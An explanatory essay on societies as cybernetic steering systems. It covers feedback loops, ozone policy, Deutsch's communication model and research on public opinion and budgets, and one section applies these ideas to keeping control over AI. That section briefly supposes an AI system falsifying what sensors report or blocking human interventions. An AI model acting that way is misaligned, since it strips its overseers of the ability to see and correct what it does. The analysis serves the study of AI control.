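# Societies as Cybernetic Steering Systems and Their Capacity to Control AI

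## What it means to describe a society as a steering system

Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in systems of any kind, including machines, organisms, firms and states. Its name comes from the Greek *kybernetes*, meaning steersman. A steersman watches the ship's heading, sees when wind or tide has pushed it off course, turns the rudder and checks the heading again. Political cybernetics describes whole societies in this way. It covers how people in a society find out what condition it is in, what they compare that condition with, what they can do about the difference, and how they learn whether their actions worked.

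People often ask whether society, or humanity, can control artificial intelligence. The question assumes that something as scattered as a society can control anything. Cybernetics describes what such control would involve.

### The feedback loop

A thermostat set to 20 °C has all the parts of a steering system. The thermometer is the sensor. The 20 °C setting is the reference value, the goal state against which the thermostat compares each reading. If the room is colder, the thermostat acts by switching on the heating. The room warms, the thermometer registers the change, and the cycle repeats. A disturbance is anything that pushes the temperature away from the reference value, such as an open window or a cold night. Engineers call this cycle a feedback loop, and whatever does the sensing, comparing and acting is the controller.

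The thermostat needs no information about which disturbance has occurred, because it responds only to the gap between the reading and the setting. However, as Heylighen and Joslyn (2001) point out in *Cybernetics and Second-Order Cybernetics*, feedback can correct an error only after it appears. Feedback still works well when errors grow slowly. A sensitive thermostat, for example, can start the heating after a drop of a tenth of a degree. Sudden disturbances call for feedforward, which means acting on early warning, as a thermostat with an outdoor thermometer could. But forecasts are sometimes wrong, for instance when somebody has just switched on the oven, and without feedback the errors accumulate.

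The thermostat's feedback is negative, in the sense that the response opposes the deviation. In positive feedback the response adds to it. People with colds sneeze, the virus spreads, and more people catch colds; arms races work the same way. Heylighen and Joslyn write the simplest case as

Δy(t + Δt) = k Δy(t)

where Δy is the deviation from the reference value, and they call the feedback negative when k is below zero. With k = −0.5, a room 4 degrees too warm is next 2 degrees too cold, then 1 degree too warm, and so on towards the setting. With k = 2 the deviation runs 4, 8, 16. The size of k matters as well as its sign. At k = −2 each correction overshoots by more than the last, so the swings grow even though the feedback is negative.

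Negative feedback alone is not control. When rabbits multiply, they eat down the grass, hunger then reduces their numbers, and the population drifts back to where it was, though nobody set that level as a target. Heylighen and Joslyn distinguish this effortless stability from goal-directed behaviour, in which a system must work to hold a state that would not otherwise last. Societies have many self-correcting processes that are more like the rabbit population than like a thermostat, which works to hold a set temperature.

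### From machines to politics

The mathematician Norbert Wiener gave the field its modern name in his book *Cybernetics* (1948), which drew on wartime work on automatic machinery and aiming artillery. Plato and the nineteenth-century physicist André-Marie Ampère had both used the word for the art of government. In the 1950s, the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby made the theory more exact. He described control as keeping a few essential variables, such as body temperature, within limits, and showed that a controller needs a range of responses to match the range of disturbances it faces, a result known as the law of requisite variety.

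The political scientist David Easton brought this way of thinking into the study of politics, first in 1953 and at length in *A Systems Analysis of Political Life* (1965). In Easton's model, a political system's inputs are demands, such as a call for better transport, and support, meaning people's willingness to go along with the system. The system turns these inputs into decisions and policies, which are its outputs. People react to the effects of these outputs, and their reactions return to the system as feedback, in the form of new demands and more or less support. Karl Deutsch, writing in the same years, paid closer attention to the channels that carry the messages.

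If the government responds to demands for transport with a new bus line, passengers judge it against the service they wanted. That desired service is their reference value, and it differs from passenger to passenger. Easton's loop therefore has no single reference value, and citizens do much of the comparing.

Critics argue that the model is too abstract for evidence to refute and explains little about crises or the collapse of political systems. The complaint is fair, because if every political event counts as an input, an output or feedback, the model rules nothing out. Describing a society as a set of feedback loops is informative only where one can name the sensor, the reference value and the action, and check whether they are connected.

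### The ozone layer

The protection of the ozone layer passes that test. In 1974 the chemists F. Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina argued that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet radiation. Governments acted on this forecast by signing a framework convention in Vienna in March 1985. Two months later Joe Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey published ground-based measurements showing a deep seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, and in 1986 NASA scientists confirmed the loss with satellite data. On 16 September 1987 governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, which phases out ozone-depleting substances. It took effect on 1 January 1989, and every member of the United Nations has since ratified it. Its parties have revised it repeatedly, including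 in London in 1990, Kigali in 2016 and Quito in 2018.

| Part of the loop | Thermostat | Ozone layer |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Thermometer | Ground instruments, balloons, satellites |
| Reference value | 20 °C | Ozone levels of 1980, before the hole appeared |
| Comparison | Reading against setting | A scientific assessment every four years |
| Action | Heating on or off | Limits on production and use, and money to help poorer countries comply |
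| Disturbance | Open window, cold night | Unusual polar weather, emissions outside the limits |

The action has had results. According to the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, ozone-depleting substances in the Antarctic stratosphere have fallen by about a third from their peak around 2000, relative to the levels before the ozone hole. The 2022 assessment cited there projects that, if policies stay in place, ozone should return to its 1980 values by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere.

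Two recent years show why the comparison takes expertise. The 2025 ozone hole was among the weakest since 1992. WMO (2026) put its largest ozone shortfall at 36.7 million tons, compared with an average of 50.1 million for 1990–2010. The 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA (2026), the American weather and oceans agency, attributed its size to an unusually powerful polar vortex, the ring of wind that traps cold air over Antarctica. It also quoted a NASA-affiliated scientist's estimate that the hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had stayed at their 2000 level. A government that reacted to each year's reading would have relaxed in 2025 and been alarmed in 2026. The useful comparison is between the long-term trend and what would have happened without the treaty.

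The loop also has gaps. The protocol exempts substances that manufacturers use as feedstock for other chemicals, on the assumption that only about 0.5% of the amount produced would escape. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) concludes that industrial emissions are now delaying recovery. *Repair delayed* (Down To Earth, 2026) reports research that feedstocks and space debris could together delay it by up to a decade. *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (Arete News, 2026) reports a WMO warning that the ability to track long-term recovery is disappearing. Even so, ozone was easier to steer than most social goals would be, because scientists could measure what mattered and agree on a past level to aim for.

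### Loops without a single will

The central claim of political cybernetics is that a group of institutions can control something together even if none of them controls it alone. The protection of the ozone layer is an example. WMO coordinates observations, panels of scientists assess them, and governments negotiate limits and enforce them at home. WMO's *Expanding the Watch* describes a separate Multilateral Fund, under its own executive committee, which pays for compliance in developing countries and works through three UN agencies, the World Bank and bilateral agencies. None of these bodies runs the whole feedback loop, and they need not share a motive.

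When something goes wrong, someone who sees a society as a steering system looks for a fault in the feedback loop, such as a failed sensor, a report that never reached anyone able to act, or an action too weak for the disturbance. The more familiar view treats a group as one agent that forms an intention and carries it out as a person does, as when people say that Britain decides or industry wants something. This view leads people to look for a bad decision or a missing leader. It also implies that collective control requires some place where a common will forms, so that humanity, which has no world government, can hardly control anything. The feedstock problem is a fault in the feedback loop. A better leader in 1987 might well have accepted the same 0.5% assumption, and the remedy is to measure the emissions and connect the measurement to the limits.

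*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defends the wider view, arguing that whatever is in control need not be one mind or one chain of command. Its example is research communities, which span continents and reliably produce research without a central office to approve their work. The paper also cites the response to ozone depletion as a working control loop on the scale of humanity, yet holds that humanity has no defined seat of authority, no explicit objectives and no deliberately designed loop. But governments deliberately designed much of the ozone response, so humanity has built at least one steering system for a particular goal, though it may have no general one.

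The picture of society as a single agent still has some advantages. It suits an army or a tightly run firm, and it makes clear whom to hold responsible, which a web of loops can obscure. The loop picture also makes it easy to look at any stable outcome, decide afterwards that it was the goal, and conclude that society was in control. The rabbit example illustrates this mistake, and Chin and colleagues accept that attributing goals to a diffuse group is rather subjective. Control can exist without a unified will, but it requires some process by which people set reference values and can change them.

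### Setting goals and achieving them

Chin and colleagues put that requirement first in their definition of control. To be in control is to be able to set goals that are plausibly attainable but not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. A goal is a desired state of the world, or a set of such states. Nobody controls the sunrise, because it happens whatever anyone does, and someone who wins a fair lottery is lucky rather than in control. The definition separates the entity that sets a goal from the system that achieves it, though the two can overlap. For example, the United States set the goal of a moon landing, and part of the country, up to 400,000 workers at the peak, became the system that achieved it.

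Four conditions follow.

1. The entity must be able to set goals and to reset them when they fail or stop being worth pursuing. A group that cannot agree on any goal fails here, and so does one that cannot drop a hopeless goal.
2. The system needs a working loop of sensing, decision-making and intervention. The decision-maker also needs a good enough model of its surroundings to foresee what an intervention will do.
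3. The system needs requisite variety: responses that are strong enough, frequent enough and different enough for the disturbances it meets. A thermostat that took one reading a year would fail however powerful the heating.
4. The goals of the parts must be sufficiently aligned with the goals of the whole, and with one another wherever their work overlaps. A delivery company needs drivers who want to arrive on time. It has no stake in whether they play the guitar at home.

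The conditions can conflict. Strict rules keep drivers following the company's plan but leave them fewer ways to cope with a closed road, so alignment often reduces variety. The Multilateral Fund eases a similar conflict in the ozone case by lowering the cost of compliance for countries with other priorities.

Control comes in degrees and always concerns particular goals. Chin and colleagues write it as a function f(g, s), which returns "yes" when system s can reliably achieve goal g. An entity controls g if at least one system available to it makes the answer "yes". A country could therefore be able to protect the ozone layer but unable to house its population. The function is more a notation than a measurement, because the paper leaves the meaning of "plausible" and "reliable" to context. The framework can be used to identify where control is failing, but not to measure how much control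 a society has.

### Control over AI and control over outcomes

In most writing on AI, "loss of control" means that people can no longer constrain an AI system. Chin and colleagues ask instead whether people can still get what they care about, such as a dependable food supply. The payments company Klarna, for example, kept control over its AI assistant but for a time lost control over the quality of its service. The assistant replaced much of the customer-service workforce. It handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month and resolved routine queries in under two minutes, compared with an average of eleven for human staff. Service then deteriorated, especially in unusual cases. Klarna detected the error through its own feedback loop, and the chief executive conceded that the cost-cutting had gone too far and promised to rehire.

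For this reason, according to the paper, people can lose control without any AI gaining it, and systems far short of superintelligence can cause that loss. Disruption is enough, for instance when AI-generated material swamps an institution or when many institutions come to depend on a few suppliers. People might also secure the outcomes they want without directing each AI system in detail, much as a delivery company shapes what its drivers do through rules and bonuses without operating their steering wheels.

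How realistic that hope is depends on how strongly the systems can push back. Heylighen and Joslyn note that a control loop is symmetrical, so the environment can also be seen as a controller imposing its own goal. One side counts as the controller because its actions affect the other side more than the reverse. A thermostat has that advantage because the walls keep out most of the cold and the fuel supply is ample. Klarna had it too, since it could cut back the assistant's role. An AI system able to falsify what the sensors report, or to block an intervention, would take the advantage away, and controlling outcomes would then depend on controlling that system after all.

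## Government as a network of communication channels

Karl Deutsch wanted to know what happens to information after it reaches a government and before the government responds. Deutsch (1912–1992), a political scientist from Prague, befriended Norbert Wiener at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and applied Wiener's cybernetics to politics in *The Nerves of Government* (1963). He thought earlier observers had often assessed states by their strength, or had described laws and institutions as an anatomist describes a skeleton. He proposed to study the nerves, meaning the channels that carry messages and decisions. Carradore (2013), in *Cibernetica e ordine sociale*, counts the book among the first fully cybernetic accounts of political life.

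### From message to action

Suppose a new disease is spreading and a government wants to keep its hospitals from overflowing. In Deutsch's model, the government begins by taking in information. Case reports from clinics and laboratories are primary messages, which refer to events outside the government. The government also needs secondary messages, which refer to other messages. A warning that the northern laboratories report a week late is one example. Secondary messages let a government know that it knows what the primary messages report. Deutsch (1966), in *Political Self-awareness, Autonomy, and Sovereignty*, suggested that this is perhaps the simplest pattern of what people call consciousness.

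Officials then compare the reports with memory, such as records of earlier outbreaks, and may combine old pieces of knowledge into a new plan. But in a speech reproduced in *Karl W. Deutsch* (Taylor and Russett, 2020), Deutsch said that memory cannot supply what nobody has experienced, and that people cannot recombine knowledge until they have broken it into parts. He concluded that a society needs openness to new experience and critics who take existing ideas apart.

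A government cannot attend to every message, so it must select. According to Hoffert's *A Political Vision for the Organic Model* (1975), Deutsch defined a value, at its crudest, as a repeated preference for one class of messages over others. A health ministry that always reads the hospital figures before the school figures has a value in this sense, even if nobody has written it down. Selection also protects decision-makers from overload. Deutsch expected that when messages exceeded the capacity to handle them, the overload would spread to decisions, and eventually damage trust in democracy and drive citizens back into private life.

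A decision commits staff and money, and orders then travel down to the people who carry them out. Deutsch emphasised the officials in the middle of this chain, who are close enough to ordinary citizens or soldiers to stay in direct contact with them and senior enough to organise with one another. A minister who loses this middle level can still issue orders, but may know little about what happens to them.

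Finally, the results of the government's last step come back as feedback. Deutsch stressed the actual results rather than the intended ones. After ordering restaurants to close, for example, the government needs to know how many people still meet indoors.

### Load, lag, gain and lead

Deutsch used four quantities to describe how well such a system steers. They fit Wiener's wartime problem of aiming guns that had to track a moving aeroplane and fire ahead of it. Powell (1985) quotes the definitions at length in *An Analysis of Congressional Process*.

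| Measure | Meaning | In an epidemic | Effect on the chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load | How far and how fast the target moves relative to the system | How fast infections spread and the disease changes | Lowers it |
| Lag | Time from receiving information to carrying out the response | Days spent interpreting reports, deciding and changing habits | Lowers it |
| Gain | How much behaviour actually changes with each corrective step | How sharply contacts between people fall after an order | Raises it up to a point, then may lower it |
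| Lead | How far ahead of the latest signals the system predicts accurately | How many days ahead the forecasts of cases are right | Raises it |

An invented epidemic shows how the measures interact. Suppose there are 1,000 infections and the number doubles every week. Officials take a week to notice, a week to decide and a week to get people to change their habits, so there are 8,000 infections by the time the response takes effect. Saving one week would halve that number. If the load were heavier, with infections doubling twice a week, there would be 64,000 after the same three weeks. An accurate forecast three weeks ahead would let the government prepare for 8,000 infections while there were still 1,000.

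The first of those three weeks falls outside Deutsch's formal definition of lag, which starts when information arrives. But in applying his measures to governments, he also asked how long policymakers take to become aware of a new situation, how much delay consultation adds, and whether news travels faster from the top or after some social or occupational group has accepted it. These questions are useful because a government can shorten some delays more safely than others. Cutting out consultation saves time, but people may comply less readily with an order they had no say in, and then the gain falls.

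Gain is the hardest of the four to get right. Deutsch compared governing to driving on an icy road, where the driver must anticipate a skid early enough to correct it with small movements of the wheel. Reacting too slowly or too violently makes the skid worse. A government that closes everything after a few cases and reopens everything after a good week is overcorrecting, and the mathematics of delay can show when such corrections cause new swings.

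Deutsch said lead always helps, which is true largely by definition because only accurate prediction counts as lead. A confident but wrong forecast sends the government in the wrong direction sooner.

### Will and power

Deutsch described will as a set of fairly settled preferences and inhibitions that a group draws from its past experience and uses to guide its actions and restrict its later experience. On this account, having made up one's mind partly means no longer listening to certain messages, though people usually count a strong will as a political asset.

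A government has to shut out some information, because if it reopened its decision with every new report, it would never carry one out. Wiener and two colleagues described an extreme case in 1943, which Carradore recounts. A snake can strike at a frog without using any signal from the frog once the strike has begun, because the movement is too quick to correct. The strike can succeed because the frog has hardly any time to move. Conditions have plenty of time to change during a two-year policy, so shutting out information for that long is far more dangerous.

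Deutsch's definition of power follows the same reasoning. Having power means making the environment or another person give way instead of giving way oneself, so power is "the ability to afford not to learn". Dieter Senghaas, a German peace researcher, finds this subtler than most definitions. His *Practising Politics with Alert Senses* (2012) describes power as an indispensable resource that can also blind the people who hold it. A powerful government can keep a mistaken policy going because others adapt to it. That works for a time with citizens and weaker neighbours, but not with a virus, whose spread a government cannot stop by command.

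Deutsch's definitions suggest how unity and power could make a society steer worse, which counts against the idea that control requires a single will. People who share one will tend to ignore the same messages, so fewer of them notice when a policy is failing. Power then delays the consequences that would have forced a correction. The society keeps acting at full strength but no longer compares its results with its goals.

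Deutsch cared most about the case of nationalism, which he had watched destroy the Europe of his youth. He called an ideology extreme to the extent that the unrealistic messages it prefers override urgent and relevant ones, and moderate to the extent that realistic messages still get through and affect decisions. This definition, which Alker quotes in *The Power of Networks*, depends on how a movement handles information, not on its aims. Alker also quotes Deutsch on Leviathan, Thomas Hobbes's image of the state as one giant man composed of its subjects. Deutsch wrote that Leviathan may see further than his components but may be "more slow-witted" than they are.

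Division is not good in itself, because a cabinet that cannot agree may hear every message and still have no policy to correct. A society needs enough will to finish what it starts, but it also needs some people who keep collecting reports of what is going wrong while it does so.

### How governments stop learning

Deutsch held that a social system can survive only if it can learn. Senghaas lists six ways Deutsch thought learning breaks down, and the epidemic provides an example of each.

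1. The system loses the resources and instruments it needs to overcome obstacles around it. The health service runs out of tests.
2. Less information flows between the system and the outside world. Foreign laboratories stop sharing their findings.
3. Internal controls fail, so the system can no longer check and guide its own actions. Ministers issue rules and never find out whether anyone follows them.
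4. Memory loses its depth. The people who managed the last epidemic have retired, and nobody can find their records.
5. The system can no longer rearrange some of its parts. Nurses cannot move from a quiet region to a crowded one.
6. The system can no longer restructure itself fundamentally. Everybody knows that the responsible agency is the wrong one for the job, and it stays in charge.

Deutsch did not think that less power always meant better learning, because a government that loses resources also loses power. A government needs enough power to act, but power becomes dangerous when the government has so much that it suffers no consequences from its mistakes.

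Legal caution can also close a channel, even when no one is being stubborn. The Niskanen Center's *When politics dams feedback* reports an argument by Jennifer Pahlka, who writes about reforming American government. She argues that fear of lawsuits often leads to rules that shield the bureaucracy from reprisal but also cut it off from feedback and knowledge of itself. This can happen even if each rule is a sensible precaution.

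Learning takes spare capacity as well as information. Deutsch defined learning capacity by comparing a system's uncommitted resources with its committed ones and with the range of responses a new problem requires. If every bed in a hospital is full and every nurse is on shift, the staff may know exactly what a new disease requires and still be unable to do it. That hospital looks efficient by ordinary standards, which is one reason governments find it hard to defend spare capacity in a budget.

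### Organisations that watch a few variables

In Deutsch's model, a government must gather information, remember, invent new responses and reconsider its goals. John Steinbruner, an American scholar of security policy, argued in *The Cybernetic Theory of Decision* (1974) that organisations often function with much less than this.

In Steinbruner's account, an organisation watches a few variables and tries to keep each within a tolerable range. When one strays, the organisation applies a response from a small stock of routines. Like a thermostat, it does not calculate the consequences. It copes with uncertainty largely by ignoring most of it. Steinbruner was arguing against the view that decision-makers list their options, estimate the outcome of each, weigh one value against another and choose the best.

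Large organisations also divide a complex problem among units, each of which tracks its own variables. In the epidemic, the health ministry may track hospital beds, the education ministry school attendance, and the finance ministry the deficit. All three can do reasonably well by their own measures while nobody weighs the harm of closing schools against the benefit of freeing hospital beds.

Steinbruner's main case was the Multilateral Force, an American plan of the early 1960s for a NATO fleet with nuclear missiles and crews from several countries. Its advocates in Washington pressed for it despite weak support in Europe, and the fleet was never created. To explain such persistence, Steinbruner drew on cognitive psychology, especially the tendency to discount evidence against existing beliefs, which is close to what Deutsch meant by will.

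Monitoring a few variables takes little time or effort, and it works as long as they still reflect what matters. If a new variant keeps patients in hospital twice as long, a ministry that counts only admissions will not notice that beds are running out.

### Objections to Deutsch's model

Critics have called the model a metaphor, and Wiener himself had doubts about applying cybernetics to social science. He wrote that observers change the communities they study and cannot study society from outside because they belong to it. Deutsch publicly disputed this scepticism in 1975. More generally, he argued that all knowledge uses models, so the choice is between better and worse ones. Hoffert lists Deutsch's criteria for a good model, which should be relevant, economical, rigorous and original, generate many combinations, and apply beyond the problem that prompted it. The four measures differ in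 relevance. Lag is hardly a metaphor, since anyone with the documents can count the days between a report and an order. Gain is closer to one, because a school closure and a travel ban have no obvious common unit.

The lack of measurement is more damaging. Powell tried to turn Deutsch's book into a simulation of the United States Congress, and produced a causal diagram and a list of more than forty variables, including "propensity to invent", but gave no measured value for any of them. Powell presented this as an initial effort. Alker reports that Deutsch and Wiener's own unpublished attempt to model how two countries respond to each other's policies had five pages of matrix equations but far too little data to estimate them.

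Deutsch set up the Yale Political Data Program and assembled figures on trade, mail, population movements and the spread of languages (Merritt, Russett and Dahl, 2001, *Karl Wolfgang Deutsch*). He also studied the ratio of a country's internal to its external communications as a sign of self-preoccupation. These figures measure how much passes through the channels, but a country with busy channels can still steer badly. *Aplikovatelnost teorie komunikace na zkoumání politických systémů* (Váňa, 2014) reworks the theory into six abilities that a political system needs to remain viable. Other political scientists have directly measured one important connection, how closely policy follows public opinion.

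Carradore objects that cybernetics describes society as a self-regulating order, and so fits a tradition in social science that treats conflict as something to absorb and administer. That description fits a thermostat better than it fits Deutsch's theory. Deutsch sorted systems into self-destructive, unviable, viable and self-developing ones, and judged the others by the standard of the last. A government that keeps everything as it is, and cannot restructure itself when it must, has the sixth failure on his list. Still, he wrote much more about how a system might change itself than about people who want to bring it down.

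The book often presents conflict as escalation. Deutsch treated arms races as amplifying feedback and suggested answering each step with a smaller one, so that the sequence dies out. His example was President Kennedy's announcement in March 1962 that the United States would answer the Soviet series of atmospheric nuclear tests with a smaller series of its own unless there was an early agreement to ban nuclear tests.

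That is a contest between two strong states, and domination is a harder case for the model. Deutsch called power one of the currencies of politics, but he thought the essence of politics was dependably coordinating people's efforts towards the goals of society. Hoffert notes that many readers took this as hostility to politics. Senghaas replies that Deutsch never separated communication from power relations or from material and institutional conditions, and Merritt and colleagues give some support for this. Deutsch warned that a union of unequal partners can make it look legitimate for the strong to exploit the weak, and that its apparent stability can hide growing unrest. His definition of power also helps to explain domination, since rulers can most easily avoid learning when other people suffer for their mistakes. The four measures, however, don't cover who suffers or who chose the goal.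 A dictator with an efficient secret police could have short lags and excellent forecasts, and steer very competently towards a goal that most citizens reject.

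## How closely democratic governments follow feedback from the public

Deutsch's theory lacked measurements. In the 1990s the American political scientist Christopher Wlezien found a part of the feedback loop that researchers could measure. Governments publish budgets every year, and pollsters regularly ask people whether the government spends too much or too little. Researchers can compare the two to see whether public opinion responds to changes in spending and whether governments then adjust spending to match.

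### The public as a thermostat

Wlezien's thermostatic model treats the public's demand for more or less policy as a gap:

R(t) = P\*(t) − P(t)

P is the actual level of policy in year t, P\* is the level the public would prefer, and R is the demand for more. When R is negative, the public wants less. A second equation describes the government's response:

ΔP(t) = a + b R(t−1) + c Z(t−1) + e(t)

ΔP is the change in policy, and b measures how strongly policy responds to the previous year's demand. Z is other influences, such as which party governs, a is any constant drift, and e is whatever the equation leaves unexplained. The equation uses the previous year's demand because governments make most of their budget decisions the year before they spend the money.

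Suppose the public wants spending of 120 and gets 100. If b is 0.5 and nothing else affects spending, the government closes half the gap each year.

| Year | Actual spending | Demand for more | Next year's change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 20 | +10 |
| 1 | 110 | 10 | +5 |
| 2 | 115 | 5 | +2.5 |

Demand fades even though nobody has changed their mind, so a poll that shows falling support for more spending does not necessarily mean that people have turned against a programme. They may have got most of what they wanted. The coefficient b, which sets how much the government changes spending in response to demand, is the government's gain in Deutsch's sense. With b at zero, demand would stay at 20 for ever. With b at 2.5, spending would jump to 150 and then drop to 75, and the gap would go from 20 to −30 to 45, getting larger and changing sign each time.

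Pollsters usually ask whether the government spends too much, too little or about the right amount on defence, since few people could name a figure for what it should spend. Wlezien subtracted the percentage answering "too much" from the percentage answering "too little" and called the result net support. If 45% say too little and 20% say too much, net support is +25.

Wlezien (1995), in *The Public as Thermostat*, compared yearly changes in net support for spending with yearly changes in the sums Congress appropriated for defence and five social programmes between 1977 and 1991. He could not observe the public's preferred level of spending (P\*) directly, so he used stand-ins for it. For defence, he used the percentage of Americans who disliked the Soviet Union minus the percentage who liked it. For social spending, he used people's expectations about the economy.

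Each 1% real increase in defence appropriations lowered net support for more defence spending by 2.7 points, with attitudes to the Soviet Union held constant. The figure was still about 2.5 without 1981 and 1982, the years of the largest increases. The equation behind these estimates also has a constant of 11.5 points a year, which implies that the preferred level of defence spending kept rising. Appropriations therefore had to grow by roughly 4.3% a year in real terms to keep net support for more spending steady.

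The public reacted far less to social spending than to defence spending. People did not react reliably to the budgets of individual programmes, apart from welfare, but they did react to the total for all five, by 0.18 points for each 1%. Wlezien attributes this to news of cuts to "social programs" in general reaching more people than news of the education budget. The defence result rests on only 15 yearly observations, so the exact size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

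### The United States, Britain and Canada

In *Degrees of Democracy*, Soroka and Wlezien (2004) estimated both equations for the United States, Britain and Canada. They expected federalism to make it harder for people to tell what "the government" is doing, because several governments share responsibility for a policy. They also expected an American president to follow opinion more reliably than a British or Canadian cabinet, because Congress can correct a president's proposals year by year, whereas a cabinet largely controls the parliament that is meant to check it.

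| Country | Did the public react to spending? | Did spending follow demand? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes, in all six areas studied | Yes, in all but spending on cities |
| Britain | Yes, strongly for defence, health and education, weakly for roads | Only for defence and health |
| Canada | Mostly to social spending as a whole | Only for welfare and health |

The British public watched spending most closely. A rise of £1 billion in defence spending, about 4%, cut net support by 15 points, while a rise of $10 billion in the United States, about 3.3%, cut it by 2.1 points. Yet British governments mostly failed to act on what the public told pollsters, so the feedback loop had working sensing but a weak connection to action. Where British governments did respond, they were no less responsive than American ones. A 22-point rise in net support for defence added roughly 3% to the defence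 budget in either country.

The American results are less robust than they appear in the table. When the model included public debt, spending reliably followed public demand only in welfare, health and the environment. Soroka and Wlezien then dropped debt, partly because it correlated so strongly with party control, and the effect became reliable for defence and education too. They also point out that voters and politicians may both be reacting to something else. If a foreign threat alarms both groups, defence spending will appear to follow public opinion even if that opinion had no influence on politicians. Three countries are also too few to separate the effects of their institutions from those of their other differences.

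### Reacting to the party in power

It is odd that the model works, because most people pay little attention to politics and almost none to appropriations. The Niskanen Center's *How Does the Public Move Right When Policy Moves Left?* (2022) reports that Soroka and Wlezien later found that newspapers and television give a good signal of which way national policy is heading, and that the public as a whole picks it up, including people who are not especially well informed.

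Coggins, Stimson and colleagues (2018), in *Beyond the Thermostat*, suggest a simpler explanation, in which Americans need to know only which party holds the White House and what that party usually does. In their example, policy runs on a scale from 0 to 100, where lower numbers mean more government. Democratic governments make policy at 30 and Republican ones at 70. A third of voters want policy to the left of 30, a third between 30 and 70, and a third to the right of 70. Under a Democratic president, only the first group wants the government to do more, so support for more government is 33.3%. Under a Republican, the middle group joins it, and support doubles to 66.7% even though no voter has changed position.

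If Coggins and colleagues are right, opinion should move away from the president's party only on issues where the parties regularly disagree. They tested this on American survey series, many of which cover half a century. Opinion moved in the expected direction on 20 of 21 strongly partisan issues, such as taxation and health, and about half of those 20 shifts were statistically significant. On ten issues where the parties usually agree or only occasionally disagree, opinion moved away from the president's party on four, and none of those shifts was significant. The ten include crime and Social Security, which many voters care about, so the result counts against Soroka and Wlezien's view that the thermostat works wherever an issue is important enough. However, Coggins and colleagues sorted the issues by their own judgement, and they describe their results more as illustrations of a pattern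 than as formal tests.

Support for equal rights for Black Americans, women and gay people was another exception, rising over decades whichever party governed. The preferred level P\* itself shifted because of social movements and because younger generations replaced older ones. Such exceptions may not be permanent. Democracy Fund's *Pushed and Pulled* raises the possibility that American attitudes to race and immigration now respond thermostatically too.

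Judging policy by party label makes the public a less exact sensor than Wlezien's original model implies. Atkinson, Coggins and colleagues, in *The Dynamics of Public Opinion*, think people usually infer the direction of policy correctly. But they also describe how voters came to see President Obama's health reform as decidedly liberal, although its central requirement that people buy insurance came from the conservative Heritage Foundation. Voters who rely on party labels can demand a correction when policy has hardly moved, and miss a change that both parties support.

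### Long calm and sudden jumps

The thermostat studies estimate an average response, which can hide long periods of no response. Suppose the public wants spending on flood defences to rise by 2% a year. One government grants the increase every year, while another leaves spending unchanged for nine years and then raises it by 22% after a flood. After ten years spending has reached the same level in both countries, but people in the second had inadequate flood defences for most of that time.

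The American political scientists Bryan Jones and Frank Baumgartner argue that government policy often changes little for long periods and then changes sharply, a pattern they call punctuated equilibrium, after a term from evolutionary biology. Officials face more problems than they can attend to, and defenders of an existing policy can say it has stood the test of time. Small adjustments go through without senior officials getting involved, but large ones have to wait until something discredits the policy. Other institutions then claim the issue, and their interest lends weight to rival ideas, which attract more institutions. This positive feedback can change policy a lot in a short time.

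*Discrediting the Status Quo* (Baumgartner, 2012) connects this account with John Padgett's 1980 model of budgeting, which has a parameter for how much confidence analysts place in their earlier estimates. When their confidence is high, analysts can ignore new information.

The evidence comes from the distribution of budget changes. If a government weighed many independent pressures and adjusted each budget in proportion, the yearly changes should roughly follow a bell curve, with many moderate changes and very few extreme ones. Baumgartner plots almost 4,000 yearly changes in about 60 categories of American federal spending from 1947 to 2008. The great majority lie between −5% and +15%, forming a tall central peak. But extreme cuts and increases are far more common than a bell curve would predict, and some increases are so large that he had to group the most extreme ones at +150% to fit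 them on the graph.

The same shape appears when he combines the categories into 17 broad functions, and again for the whole federal budget since 1791. The total fell by more than half in three of those years and rose by more than 150% in five. Wars account for many of those jumps, but they cannot be the whole explanation, because total spending has been fairly stable since 1947 while its components have kept jumping.

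Jones, Baumgartner and colleagues (2009), in *A General Empirical Law of Public Budgets*, found the pattern in several countries, and its strength varied with their formal institutions. The word "law" calls for some caution. Fatke (2020), in *How to Assess Power Law Behavior Using Stochastic Process Methods*, warns that political scientists have rarely tested rigorously for power laws, a particular mathematical form of fat tail, and have mostly judged them by looking at graphs. The fat tails exist whether or not they follow a power law.

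The budget figures are better evidence that governments underreact than that they then overreact, though this research is often summarised as showing both. In the flood example, a 22% increase after nine years of neglect is a large jump, but it is exactly what the public wanted all along. A jump may also be a proportionate response to an unusually large shock. Identifying an overreaction requires comparing the new level with the preferred level, P\*, and the distribution of budget changes contains no information about P\*.

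### Whose signals carry gain

In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page asked whether American governments give some people's preferences more weight than others'. They studied 1,779 proposed policy changes that pollsters had asked the public about between 1981 and 2002. For each one, they estimated support among people at the middle of the income distribution and among people richer than 90% of the population, recorded the positions of major interest groups, and checked whether the change happened within four years.

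Considered alone, the views of middle-income Americans predicted policy. But when Gilens and Page included the views of the affluent and of interest groups in the same equation, the independent effect of middle-income views (their gain, in cybernetic terms) fell almost to zero. Policy did respond to the affluent. A change that a fifth of them supported had about an 18% chance of adoption, compared with about 45% for one that four-fifths supported.

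Critics replied that rich and middle-income people mostly want the same things. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien reanalyzed the same data in *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017) and found that majorities of both groups agreed on about 90% of the proposals. On the 185 where they disagreed, the rich got their way 53% of the time and the middle-income group 47%. Omar Bashir had argued in 2015, using simulations, that Gilens and Page's statistical test tends to understate the middle-income group's influence.

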